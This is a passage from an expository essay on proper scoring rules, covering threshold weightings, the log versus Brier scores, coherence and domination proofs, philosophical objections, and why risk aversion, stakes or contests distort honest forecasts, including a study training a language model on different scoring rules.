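For the Brier score with q = 0.7, the arch has a height of 0.21 and a slope of −0.4. The tangent there has a height of 0.21 + 0.28 = 0.49 at 0 and 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09 at 1, which are the two penalties in the table. Someone who believes 0.5 but says 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.29, the height of the tangent at 0.5. The arch has a height of 0.25 at that point, and the gap of 0.04 is (0.5 − 0.7)².

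The recipe also covers every proper rule. Under any scoring rule, the expected penalty for a fixed q is a straight line in p, so each possible forecast gives one line. If we take the lowest line at every p, we get a concave curve. When the rule is proper, the lowest line at p is the one for q = p, so each line touches the curve at its own forecast. (If the curve has a corner, several lines touch it there, and the rule may use any of them.)

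According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy gave the first general description of proper rules in 1956, for events with a finite number of outcomes. Leonard Savage developed the idea in 1971 as a foundation for subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery name the theorem describing proper rules after both men, and prove a rigorous version that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities.

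### Scores as the cost of decisions

Dawid gives a less abstract construction than choosing an arch, in which the penalties come from a decision that someone has to make. Each act in the decision problem has a fixed loss for each outcome. The forecaster states q, the act that would be best if q were right is taken, and her penalty is the resulting loss. If she believes p, she expects the smallest loss from the act that is best for p. Stating p leads to that act, so no other forecast can lower her expected penalty. Every decision problem therefore yields a proper score.

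For example, Höltgen's case of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella gives a rule for scoring the stated probability of rain. If that probability is above 0.25, the penalty is 1 unit on a dry day. If it is lower, the penalty is 3 units on a wet day. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has no reason to state one below 0.25, but she also has no reason to prefer stating 0.7 to stating 0.9, because both receive the same score. The rule is proper, but it is not strictly proper because it involves only one decision.

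With many decisions, more of her belief matters. Imagine that a whole population relies on her forecast, and that each person acts if q is above a personal threshold c. Someone with threshold c loses c by acting when the event doesn't happen, and 1 − c by failing to act when it does. (The umbrella carrier has c = 0.25 and losses four times as large.) If it rains, the people who lose are those with thresholds above q, because they didn't act. If it stays dry, they are those with thresholds below q. Let w(c) be the weight given to threshold c. The total losses are

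- if it rains: the integral of (1 − c)w(c) from q to 1
- if it stays dry: the integral of c·w(c) from 0 to q.

If every threshold has the same weight, w(c) = 2, the totals are (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score. If w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the totals are −log q and −log(1 − q), which is the log score. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of this kind. Such a rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight.

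Choosing between scoring rules means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold of 1 or 99 per cent about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50 per cent, so it suits decisions that depend on small probabilities, such as whether to evacuate a valley when there may be a 1 per cent chance that a dam will fail.

Both rules are symmetric, meaning they treat an event and its opposite alike. Winkler argued that symmetric rules don't always reward skill appropriately, and called for asymmetric ones. One can make an asymmetric rule with Schervish's weights by putting more weight on one end of the probability scale than on the other.

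### Where the rules disagree

The choice of proper scoring rule makes no difference to what a risk-neutral person with a settled belief should say. Dawid illustrates this with someone who is penalised under two rules at once. Suppose she gives the probability of rain as 0.6 for the Brier score and 0.8 for the log score. Her total penalty is 0.38 if it rains and 1.97 if it doesn't. If she had said 0.75 for both, her penalty would have been 0.35 or 1.95, which is lower in either case. So she can't gain by giving a different probability for each rule.

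Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize a forecast that is far from the outcome. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no upper limit.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0 and then sees it happen gets an infinite log score, and no later success can bring down her average. This may be fair if she meant that the event was impossible, but a typing error or careless rounding would have the same effect. The Brier score, by contrast, hardly distinguishes between giving a disaster a probability of 1 in 100 and giving it 1 in 10,000, although an insurer would care a lot about the difference.

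A common compromise is to treat any forecast below 0.001 as 0.001, which caps the log score at about 6.9. The rule is then no longer strictly proper at the ends of the scale, because people who believe an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 would get the same score for saying 1 in 2,000.

The log and Brier scores also differ when an event has more than two possible outcomes. Suppose that Ann gives a home win, a draw and an away win probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and Bea gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The home side wins. Both gave a home win 0.5, so they get the same log score, 0.69. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes. Ann gets 0.375 and Bea gets 0.5, which is worse, because Bea divided the remaining probability less evenly between the draw and the away win.

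Statisticians call a rule "local" if the penalty depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. In 1979 José Bernardo proved that, under some technical conditions, the log score is the only proper local rule, apart from changes of scale and added amounts that don't depend on the forecast. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* points out that Shuford, Albert and Massengill had proved a similar result for penalties that vary smoothly with the probability, and shows that the result holds without this smoothness.

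Let s(t) be a smooth penalty that depends only on t, the probability the forecaster stated for what happened. If honesty minimizes her expected penalty, then moving a tiny bit of stated probability from one outcome to another, starting from her honest forecast, must leave the expected penalty unchanged to a first approximation. So t × s′(t), the probability of an outcome times the slope of the penalty there, must be the same for both outcomes. With three or more outcomes, the two probabilities can take almost any pair of values, so t × s′(t) must be the same number for every t. The slope is then proportional to 1/t, which means the penalty must be logarithmic. With two outcomes, the condition only compares p with 1 − p, and many rules meet it, including the Brier score. Bernardo's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the log score for a simple forecast of rain or no rain.

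Bernardo argued that a rule for judging a scientist's final conclusions should be local, meaning that only the probability given to a small interval around the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery reply that this is open to debate, and that atmospheric scientists have wanted the opposite. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecaster who put most of the probability on 19 and 21 seems better than one who put it on 5 and 35, even if both gave 20 the same probability. Meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score to reward the first forecaster. It adds up the Brier scores for "at most 18 degrees", "at most 19 degrees" and so on for every possible temperature.

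Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, give another argument for the log score. They think a detailed forecast should get the same total score whether we score it all at once or in stages. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7, and heavy rain a probability of 0.5 if it rains, so her probability of heavy rain is 0.35. If heavy rain falls, her log score for the whole forecast is −log 0.35, which equals −log 0.7 plus −log 0.5. This additivity is convenient when one survey records people's incomes to the nearest pound and another in wide bands. It matters less if the outcomes come in only one form, or if forecasts should get some credit for being nearly right.

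### Two forecasters, two rankings

The choice of rule can also determine which forecaster scores better. Suppose Ann and Bea each forecast rain on the same ten days. Ann says 0.75 every day and Bea says 0.99. It rains on nine of them.

| | Ann (0.75) | Bea (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on each wet day | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score on the dry day | 0.5625 | 0.9801 |
| Average Brier score | 0.113 | 0.098 |
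| Log score on each wet day | 0.288 | 0.010 |
| Log score on the dry day | 1.386 | 4.605 |
| Average log score | 0.398 | 0.470 |

Bea wins on the Brier score and Ann wins on the log score. Both scores are calculated correctly, and both rules are strictly proper. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest forecast has the best expected score according to the forecaster's own beliefs. That property doesn't determine how to rank two people whose forecasts are both inaccurate.

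Schervish's thresholds explain the disagreement. Over these ten days it rained 90 per cent of the time, so a person who had to follow one policy throughout should have acted if their threshold was below 0.9. Ann's forecasts misled people with thresholds between 0.75 and 0.9, who should have acted but didn't. Bea's misled people with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99, who acted but shouldn't have. The Brier score penalises Ann more because her range is wider, while the log score penalises Bea more because her range is closer to certainty. Which ranking is more useful depends on the decisions people will base on the forecasts, and there is no neutral answer if we don't know what those are.

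### Training forecasters on different rules

People also use scoring rules to train forecasters, and then the rule may affect what the forecasters come to believe as well as whether they state it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five copies of a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different strictly proper rule as the reward, and otherwise kept the training set-up the same.

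The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One example is whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. The model saw summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date and had to give the probability of an event that would be settled later. For each training question, it wrote eight answers, each with reasoning and a probability. The researchers scored each answer against the outcome and adjusted the model to make the answers that beat the average of the eight more likely.

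The five rules were the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score and two rules that put different weights on Schervish's thresholds. The spherical score, also a standard rule, divides the probability given to what happened by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Of the two weighted rules, Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) puts most near one half. In the results below, lower numbers are better. The last column measures miscalibration. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten ranges and averaged the gaps between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies.

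| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 |

All five rules improved the model. In the first table, the copy trained on the log score has the best log score and the copy trained on the Brier score has the best Brier score, but the latter's lead over the log-trained copy on the Brier score is only 0.0005 and was probably luck. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times under each of these two rules, changing only its random elements, the Brier score varied by 0.003 to 0.005 between repeats with the same rule. Averaged over the repeats, training on the log score gave slightly better results on both scores,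 0.1651 against 0.1662 for Brier and 0.513 against 0.524 for log. The advantage on the log score is better supported, because all three log-trained copies beat all three Brier-trained ones, although three runs each is not many.

Another difference persisted across the repeats. The researchers used a statistical model to split each copy's performance into bias (a tendency to go too high or too low), noise (random scatter) and information (how well the forecasts track what will happen). Training on the Brier score gave forecasts with more information, but also more bias and noise, than training on the log score. So two copies with almost the same overall score can have different faults. Someone who can average many forecasts might prefer the copy trained on the Brier score, because averaging reduces noise, while someone who has to act on a single forecast might prefer the one trained on the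 log score.

The poor results for Beta(8,8) make sense given its weights. Only 28.5 per cent of the events in the test happened, so many good forecasts would be well below one half, where this rule gives different forecasts nearly the same score. But the researchers trained the Beta(8,8) copy only once. It also wrote answers about seven times as long as the copy trained on the spherical score, so the comparison isn't quite like for like.

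None of this contradicts the theorems, which are about where the expected penalty is lowest. A model that learns from a few thousand questions never reaches that point, and the rule affects which errors it corrects first. The log score, for instance, penalizes a confident miss very heavily, so training on it strongly discourages overconfidence. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, found something similar with models that predict numerical quantities from tables of data. Changing the training score changed how well the models did on other scores, and training on a score didn't necessarily give the best results on that score. The researchers suggest choosing the training score by trial and error, like any other setting, and choosing the evaluation score to fit the decisions people will make with the forecasts.

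## Why do incoherent forecasts score worse whatever happens?

De Finetti used the squared penalty to make a second argument for coherence, which doesn't need an opponent. Suppose Mr B, who priced E at 0.8 and not-E at 0.4, states those numbers as forecasts and each is given a Brier score. If E happens, his total penalty is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.20. If it doesn't, his total is (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 1.00. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 would have reduced these penalties to 0.18 and 0.98, and he can work this out before he knows anything about E.

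One set of forecasts dominates another if it gets a lower total penalty however the events turn out. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane credit de Finetti with proving that, for a finite list of events, a set of forecasts is dominated by another set under the Brier score exactly when the same numbers, used as prices, allow a sure loss.

This doesn't mean that every coherent forecast beats every incoherent one.

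| Forecasts for E and not-E | Total penalty if E happens | Total penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 (incoherent) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The third row shows what Mr B gets if he divides both of his numbers by their total of 1.2. The new numbers are coherent, but they score worse than his originals if E happens. Only coherent pairs that give E a probability between about 0.684 and 0.707 beat his original forecasts in both cases.

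### The nearest coherent forecast

We can see where 0.7 and 0.3 come from by plotting each pair of forecasts as a point, with the forecast for E on one axis and the forecast for not-E on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The coherent pairs, which add to 1, form the straight line between the two outcomes.

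Mr B's point, (0.8, 0.4), lies off this line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.7, 0.3). The segment joining the two points meets the line at a right angle. So, by Pythagoras's theorem, his squared distance from either outcome equals the squared distance from (0.7, 0.3) to that outcome plus the squared distance between the two forecasts, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Moving to (0.7, 0.3) would therefore reduce his penalty by 0.02 whichever outcome occurs.

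Each additional event adds a dimension, but the coherent forecasts are still the possible outcomes and all their weighted averages, because a coherent person's probability for an event is the total probability of the outcomes in which it happens. For three mutually exclusive events, one of which must happen, the coherent forecasts form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

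Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give an example where one event includes another, as rain includes heavy rain. A forecaster gives heavy rain a probability of 0.95 and rain 0.55, which is incoherent because heavy rain can't be more likely than rain. The paper compares this with a coherent forecast of 0.6 for heavy rain and 0.9 for rain. The last column adds the coherent forecast nearest to the incoherent one, which gives both events 0.75.

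| What happens | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Moving to the nearest coherent forecast reduces the penalty by 0.08, the squared distance between the two forecasts, if there is heavy rain or none, and by 0.48 if there is light rain. The reductions differ because the coherent forecasts now form a solid triangle, and the nearest one is on an edge. The lines from that point to the original forecast and to the "light rain" corner form an obtuse angle. With a right angle, the reduction would equal the squared distance, by Pythagoras's theorem, but an obtuse angle makes it larger.

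The angle cannot be acute. If it were, a small step from the nearest point towards the corner would end closer to the original forecast. That step stays inside the coherent set, because the set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. So the nearest point wouldn't have been the nearest in the set.

### From squares to other proper rules

The Brier score is only one of the strictly proper rules, and the total penalty under the others isn't a squared distance. In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley asked what happens under a much wider class of penalties. The philosopher James Joyce sets out Lindley's assumptions in *Accuracy and Coherence*. Lindley assumed that the total is the sum of the penalties for the separate events, and that each penalty varies smoothly with the forecast and falls as the forecast moves towards the truth. He also set some conditions on the slopes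 near 0 and 1. He did not assume that the penalty is proper.

Let s₁(q) be the penalty for a forecast q if the event happens and s₀(q) the penalty if it doesn't, with slopes s₁′(q) and s₀′(q). Lindley proved that if no rival dominates a set of forecasts, then the numbers

t(q) = s₀′(q) / (s₀′(q) − s₁′(q))

obey the rules of probability. The formula looks arbitrary, but t(q) is simply the degree of belief for which q is the best thing to say. Someone with belief p chooses the q at which the slope of her expected penalty, p·s₁′(q) + (1 − p)s₀′(q), is zero, and solving this for p gives the formula. Under a strictly proper rule the best thing to say is what one believes, so t(q) = q, and the forecasts themselves must obey the rules of probability.

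Predd and colleagues thought that the transformation made Lindley's result hard to interpret. Joyce finds the complaint odd, because they considered only proper rules, for which the transformation changes nothing. But they did prove something stronger, that a coherent rival beats every incoherent set in every case. They assume that:

- there are finitely many events;
- the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate events;
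- the rule is strictly proper and continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the penalty jump. (Infinite penalties, as under the log score, are allowed.)

Under these assumptions, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. No other set scores at least as well as a coherent set in every case.

The second part follows almost directly from propriety. Under a coherent forecaster's probabilities, any other set of forecasts has a higher expected total than the forecaster's own. A set that never scored worse couldn't have a higher expected total, so every other set must score worse in at least one case.

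The first part needs a replacement for squared distance. Take the arch H from which one can build any proper rule, and let

d(y, q) = H(q) + (y − q)H′(q) − H(y),

which is the gap at y between the arch and its tangent at q. When y is the outcome, 0 or 1, this gap is the penalty for the forecast q, if we set the penalty for a perfect forecast at zero. For the Brier score, d(y, q) is (y − q)². Adding up the gaps for all the events gives a total, D(y, f), for a list of forecasts f and any list y. Mathematicians call this a Bregman divergence.

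Let f be an incoherent list of forecasts, let g be the coherent list with the smallest D(g, f), and let v be any possible outcome. Writing out the definitions and cancelling gives

D(v, f) − D(v, g) − D(g, f) = Σ (vᵢ − gᵢ)(H′(fᵢ) − H′(gᵢ)).

The right-hand side is the rate at which D(y, f) changes when y starts to move from g straight towards v. Every point on that path is coherent, and no coherent point has a smaller divergence than g, so the rate can't be negative. Therefore

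D(v, f) ≥ D(v, g) + D(g, f).

The left-hand side is the total penalty for f, and D(v, g) is the total penalty for g. So g does better by at least D(g, f), which is positive because f and g differ. The argument doesn't depend on which outcome v is, so g dominates f. (The slope of the arch for the log score becomes infinite at 0 and 1, and Predd and colleagues handle forecasts there separately.)

Under the log score, Mr B's forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4 give him a penalty of 0.734 if E happens and 2.526 if it doesn't. The nearest coherent pair in the new sense, about 0.710 and 0.290, would give him a penalty of 0.685 or 2.476. His penalty would again be lower by the same amount either way, about 0.049.

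### Relaxing the assumptions

Schervish and colleagues allow a different strictly proper rule for each event and also cover conditional forecasts, which are scored only if the condition is met. For example, Mr B gave 0.5 to the home side's striker playing, 0.6 to a home win if the striker plays, and 0.4 to both. His total Brier score is 0.77 if the striker plays, whether or not the home side wins, and 0.41 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.532, 0.653 and 0.347, where the third is the product of the first two, would reduce his score to at most 0.767 if the striker plays and 0.404 otherwise. The scoring argument therefore supports the product rule as well as the addition rule.

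They also show why continuity matters. If the rules are continuous only at a perfect forecast, some rival still dominates each incoherent set, but the rival's numbers may have to be drawn at random and scored by their average penalty. There may be no coherent set that dominates the incoherent one.

Pruss removed another assumption, that the total penalty is a sum. Richard Pettigrew had announced a proof without it, but that proof was flawed. Michael Nielsen and Pruss then independently found correct proofs (*Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, 2021). In a second paper, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Pruss worked out exactly how much continuity the result needs.

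When there are two outcomes and all penalties are finite, his condition can be drawn on a graph. Each coherent forecast is a point, with its penalty if E happens on one axis and its penalty if E doesn't happen on the other. Under a continuous rule, these points form an unbroken curve, and for every incoherent forecast, some point on the curve has lower penalties on both axes. If the rule is discontinuous, the curve may have a gap. An incoherent forecast can then have penalties close to the line that would bridge the gap, where no coherent forecast does better on both axes. Pruss gives a strictly proper rule with such a gap.

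Coherent forecasts can still dominate incoherent ones when the scoring rule is discontinuous. This happens, for example, if the rule adds a large fixed penalty for giving a probability of 0 to the outcome that occurred.

*Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) shows that the equivalence between bets and penalties can also fail when there are infinitely many forecasts. De Finetti wanted to allow someone to give probability 0 to every number in a lottery over all the positive whole numbers. At those prices, this person would sell a ticket on every number for nothing and then owe £1 whichever number came up. But under the Brier score, no other forecasts are sure to do better. The total penalty for the zeros is always exactly 1. If a rival gives number k a probability qₖ, its total penalty when k comes up is 1 − 2qₖ plus the sum of all its squared forecasts.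 For that sum to be finite, qₖ must shrink towards 0 as k grows, so for large enough k the rival's penalty is more than 1.

### The score as distance from the truth

De Finetti's Mr B pays a penalty, so one could still object that the argument is about money, not belief. In 1998 Joyce used the same mathematics to measure how far a person's beliefs are from the truth, where the ideal is to believe every truth to degree 1 and every falsehood to degree 0. On his reading, nobody pays the score or tries to minimise it. If Mr B believes E to degree 0.8 and not-E to degree 0.4, some other pair of beliefs would be closer to the truth whether E is true or false. Joyce regards this as a fault in the beliefs themselves, even if Mr B never bets or tells anyone what he thinks.

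The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the current form of the argument, to which Pettigrew has contributed a lot. The first premise is that a reasonable measure of the quality of beliefs is continuous and strictly proper. The second is that it is irrational to hold a set of beliefs if another set is better in every case and is not itself dominated. Together with the theorem, these premises imply that rational degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.

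Aaron Bronfman objected that the advice to Mr B may depend on the measure. For example, the pair 0.710 and 0.290 dominates his beliefs under the log score but not under the Brier score, where its penalty is 1.008 if E doesn't happen. The pair 0.7 and 0.3 does better than his beliefs under both, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one coherent set will do better under every reasonable measure. If none does, any move Mr B makes could leave him further from the truth by some reasonable measure. Joyce compares this to telling people in Boston that they would be better off somewhere in Australia, when one theory of the good life ranks Sydney above Boston and Coober Pedy below it, and another does the reverse. His main reply is that the problem disappears if one measure is correct in each context, even if we don't know which. That is a substantial assumption, although he makes a good case for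 the Brier score where only accuracy matters.

### Does an exponent of 2.01 undo the proof?

Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the proof depends almost entirely on the choice of measure. The Brier score squares the distance between forecast and outcome, and changing the exponent from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 is enough to make the proof fail.

If a person gives the same number to each of three exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, the best number with an exponent of 2 is 1/3, whichever outcome occurs. With 2.01 it is about 0.3349, for a total of 1.005, and with 1.99 it is about 0.3318, for a total of 0.995. Both of these incoherent forecasts dominate the coherent forecast of 1/3 each, although with 2.01 the advantage is only about 0.000007. Larger changes to the exponent have larger effects. In an earlier draft of the chapter, *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication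 of Probabilities* (2017), Norton calculates that with 28 outcomes and an exponent of 4, the best number is 1/4 each, for a total of 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* shows that under the plain distance, the penalty is 1 for giving 0 to each of three outcomes and 4/3 for giving 1/3 to each.

The examples only work with at least three outcomes. With only E and not-E, for any exponent above 1, every incoherent pair, including Mr B's 0.8 and 0.4, still scores worse than some coherent pair whether or not E happens.

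The obvious reply is that none of these rules is proper. With an exponent of 2.01, someone who believes each of the three outcomes to degree 1/3 does best to say 0.3349. Lindley's transformation recovers the belief, since t(0.3349) = 1/3. In the case with 28 outcomes,

t(1/4) = (1/4)³ / ((1/4)³ + (3/4)³) = 1/28.

So the 28 forecasts of 1/4 come from people whose beliefs are coherent but who misreport them because the scoring rule is badly designed. If the score is a penalty on what people say, this seems to me a complete answer to Norton.

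Joyce, however, applies the score to beliefs directly, so he can't dismiss the 0.3349s as misreports. He needs a reason why a measure of accuracy should be strictly proper, and Norton thinks any such reason will assume the conclusion. Statisticians designed strictly proper rules for people whose beliefs were already probabilities, so we should expect the rules to favour probabilities.

Joyce argues that for any coherent set of probabilities, a person could learn that those are the physical chances and know nothing else relevant, as with a fair die. That person ought to adopt them as degrees of belief. It would be strange if a measure of accuracy then led the person to expect some other set to do at least as well, and only a strictly proper measure always avoids this. Hájek objects that statements about the chances themselves may not have chances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy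 adds that the same may be true of statements about ethics or mathematics. Norton objects that Joyce asks for a guarantee only for coherent beliefs. He compares this to demanding lifeboat places for the first-class passengers, which sounds harmless but leaves no room for anyone else because they fill the boat.

Robert Williams and Pettigrew offer a reason that doesn't mention chances. If exactly one of three statements is true, and someone must believe all three to the same degree, they say the most accurate degree is 1/3, the proportion that are true. A measure that raises errors to the power 2.01 fails this test because its best score is at 0.3349. Williams and Pettigrew prove that a continuous measure that adds up over statements always passes the test if and only if it is strictly proper.

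The reply takes part of coherence for granted, but it doesn't simply assume its conclusion. Propriety weights the two possible penalties by p and 1 − p, so it already treats a belief of 0.8 in E as leaving 0.2 for not-E, which Mr B denies. But propriety is a condition on one event at a time, whereas coherence also constrains how forecasts for different events fit together, so deriving coherence from propriety takes a proof. The premises of every valid argument must be at least as strong as its conclusion, so Norton's point that this holds for such a proof doesn't show that the reply is circular.

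People who don't already think of beliefs as probabilities can therefore reject the premise. In the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, for instance, someone who knows nothing about three possibilities can give 0 to each, to express a lack of evidence rather than a conviction that all three are false. They have no reason to accept that 1/3 is the most accurate number. I think Norton is right that the argument won't persuade them. But it does show that if a continuous, strictly proper rule measures inaccuracy, then incoherent beliefs are less accurate than they could have been, whatever happens.

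### Choosing among coherent forecasts

The theorem identifies faulty sets of forecasts without using the outcome, so it can't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones by what happened. Neither of two different coherent sets dominates the other. In the heavy rain example, forecasts of 0.6 for heavy rain and 0.9 for rain score better than 0.75 for both if there is light rain, and worse otherwise. De Finetti's numerologist is also coherent if his other probabilities fit with his faith in the number 7, and so is any single forecast of rain.

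Coherence may also matter much less to a forecaster's score than knowing something about the event. Moving from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers Mr B's penalty by 0.02. If E doesn't happen, his penalty is still 0.98, while someone who said 0.1 and 0.9 has a penalty of only 0.02.

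## When does the reward for honesty fail?

A strictly proper rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if she wants to minimise her expected penalty and has no other interest in what she says. Forecasters may dislike risk, profit from the event, want to beat a rival or want their record to look calibrated. Their forecasts may also affect whether the event happens, and some forecasters may have no single degree of belief to report.

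### Risk aversion

Suppose a forecaster believes in rain to degree 0.8 and receives 1 − (x − q)² pounds. If she says 0.8, she gets 96p on a wet day and 36p on a dry one, and her average payment of 84p is the highest possible. But a risk-averse person will accept a lower average in return for less variation. Economists describe such a person with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as the payment grows, so that an extra penny matters more when she has little. If her utility is the square root of the payment, she wants to maximise

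0.8√(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.2√(1 − q²).

The maximum is at a forecast of about 0.74. Forecasting 0.74 instead of 0.8 earns her 3p less on a wet day and 9p more on a dry one, and lowers her average payment by less than half a penny.

More generally, let S₁ and S₀ be her payments on a wet and a dry day, and let u′ be the value to her of an extra penny. At the best forecast,

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S₁)/u′(S₀).

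So she states her real odds multiplied by a correction factor. For a risk-neutral person the factor is 1, and she states what she believes. Here an extra penny is worth only 0.70 times as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one, so she states odds of 2.8 to 1 when her real odds are 4 to 1.

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that a risk-averse person shifts her forecast from her true belief towards one half under every strictly proper rule that pays the same for both outcomes when the forecast is one half. The more risk-averse she is, the further she moves her forecast.

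Small payments can reduce the distortion if the forecaster thinks of them as additions to her savings. If she has £100 saved and her utility is the square root of the total, she should say 0.7995. But if she considers only the payment, multiplying or dividing it by ten doesn't change her best forecast under this utility function, and Armantier and Treich show that under some others a smaller payment makes the distortion worse. Ramsey's complaint about trifles also applies to small payments.

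Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, correct the forecasts afterwards instead. They first record what a person reports for events with known chances, such as rolls of dice. If she reports 0.74 when the chance is 0.8, they take a later report of 0.74 for rain to mean that she believes the chance of rain is 0.8. They don't need to know why she misreports, so the method also works for people who treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

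The correction fails if a person gives the same report for several different beliefs. When 93 people reported probabilities for known chances between 0.05 and 1, they reported one half 15.3 per cent of the time, although that was correct only 5 per cent of the time. A report of one half guarantees the same payment whether or not the event happens, which appeals to people who hate losing, but the researcher then cannot tell a belief of 0.45 from one of 0.55.

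### Paying in lottery tickets

A researcher can also pay the forecaster with a chance of winning a fixed prize. For example, a forecaster who says 0.8 gets a 96 per cent chance of winning £8 if it rains and a 36 per cent chance if it doesn't. Because she ends up with either £8 or nothing, she should want the highest overall chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk. If she believes the probability of rain is p and states q, that chance is 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)², which is highest when she states what she believes. Economists call this method the binarized scoring rule.

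Healy points out in *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture slides updated in March 2026, that the argument itself assumes the forecaster combines her uncertainty about the rain with the known odds of the lottery and treats the result as a single chance of 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36 = 84 per cent. Experiments have mostly not supported this assumption, though the results have been better for scoring rules than for other uses of lottery payments.

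Healy prefers a list of 100 choices. In row n, the forecaster chooses between £8 if it rains and an n per cent chance of £8. If her belief is 0.8, she prefers the bet on rain in the rows before 80 and the lottery in the rows after it. The researcher picks one row at random and gives her what she chose there. Switching at the wrong row can only leave her with the option she likes less, so she has no need to combine the two kinds of uncertainty. If she does combine them, switching at q gives her an overall chance of about

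qp + (1 − q)(1 + q)/2 = ½ + ½p² − ½(p − q)².

The list is therefore the Brier score in another form, with half the penalty for misreporting.

### A stake in the event

Suppose the forecaster with the square-root utility sells umbrellas and earns an extra £1 if it rains. A dry day is now even worse for her, so she insures against it by forecasting 0.68. A homeowner with a leaking roof has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain instead. A risk-neutral umbrella seller would still say 0.8, because she gets the extra £1 on a wet day whatever she forecasts.

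If a risk-averse forecaster can also bet on rain, her forecast may stop depending on her belief at all. Suppose that a bookmaker offers a profit of k pounds for every pound she stakes. She increases her bet until another penny on it would bring her no benefit, which happens when

p × k × u′(wet) = (1 − p) × u′(dry),

where u′ now depends on her total income on each kind of day. Her best forecast satisfies

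p(1 − q) × u′(wet) = (1 − p)q × u′(dry).

Dividing one equation by the other gives (1 − q)/k = q, or q = 1/(1 + k). Her belief has dropped out. At even odds she says 0.5 for a whole range of beliefs, and shows her confidence only in the size of her bet. The researcher learns the bookmaker's odds, which he could have looked up. (This holds as long as she bets something but less than the most she can.)

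Even a risk-neutral person has a reason to misreport if the event changes what the payment is worth. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues mention payments in a currency whose exchange rate depends on the event in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. Suppose an economist is paid in pounds and believes to degree 0.8 that a crisis will halve the pound's value. Payments in a crisis are worth half as much to her, so the crisis gets a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.8, while no crisis keeps its weight of 0.2. She maximizes the expected value of her payment by reporting 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67.

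### Prizes for the best score

A contest that rewards only the best score gives forecasters a reason to differ from one another. Suppose ten forecasters all believe in rain to degree 0.7, and the one with the lowest Brier score wins £100. If they all say 0.7, they tie, and each can expect £10. But if one of them says 0.71, she wins the whole prize whenever it rains, so she can expect £70. If the other nine all say 1, she can expect £30 by saying 0.99, which wins only if it stays dry. The Brier score is strictly proper, but in this contest her best forecast depends on what the others say.

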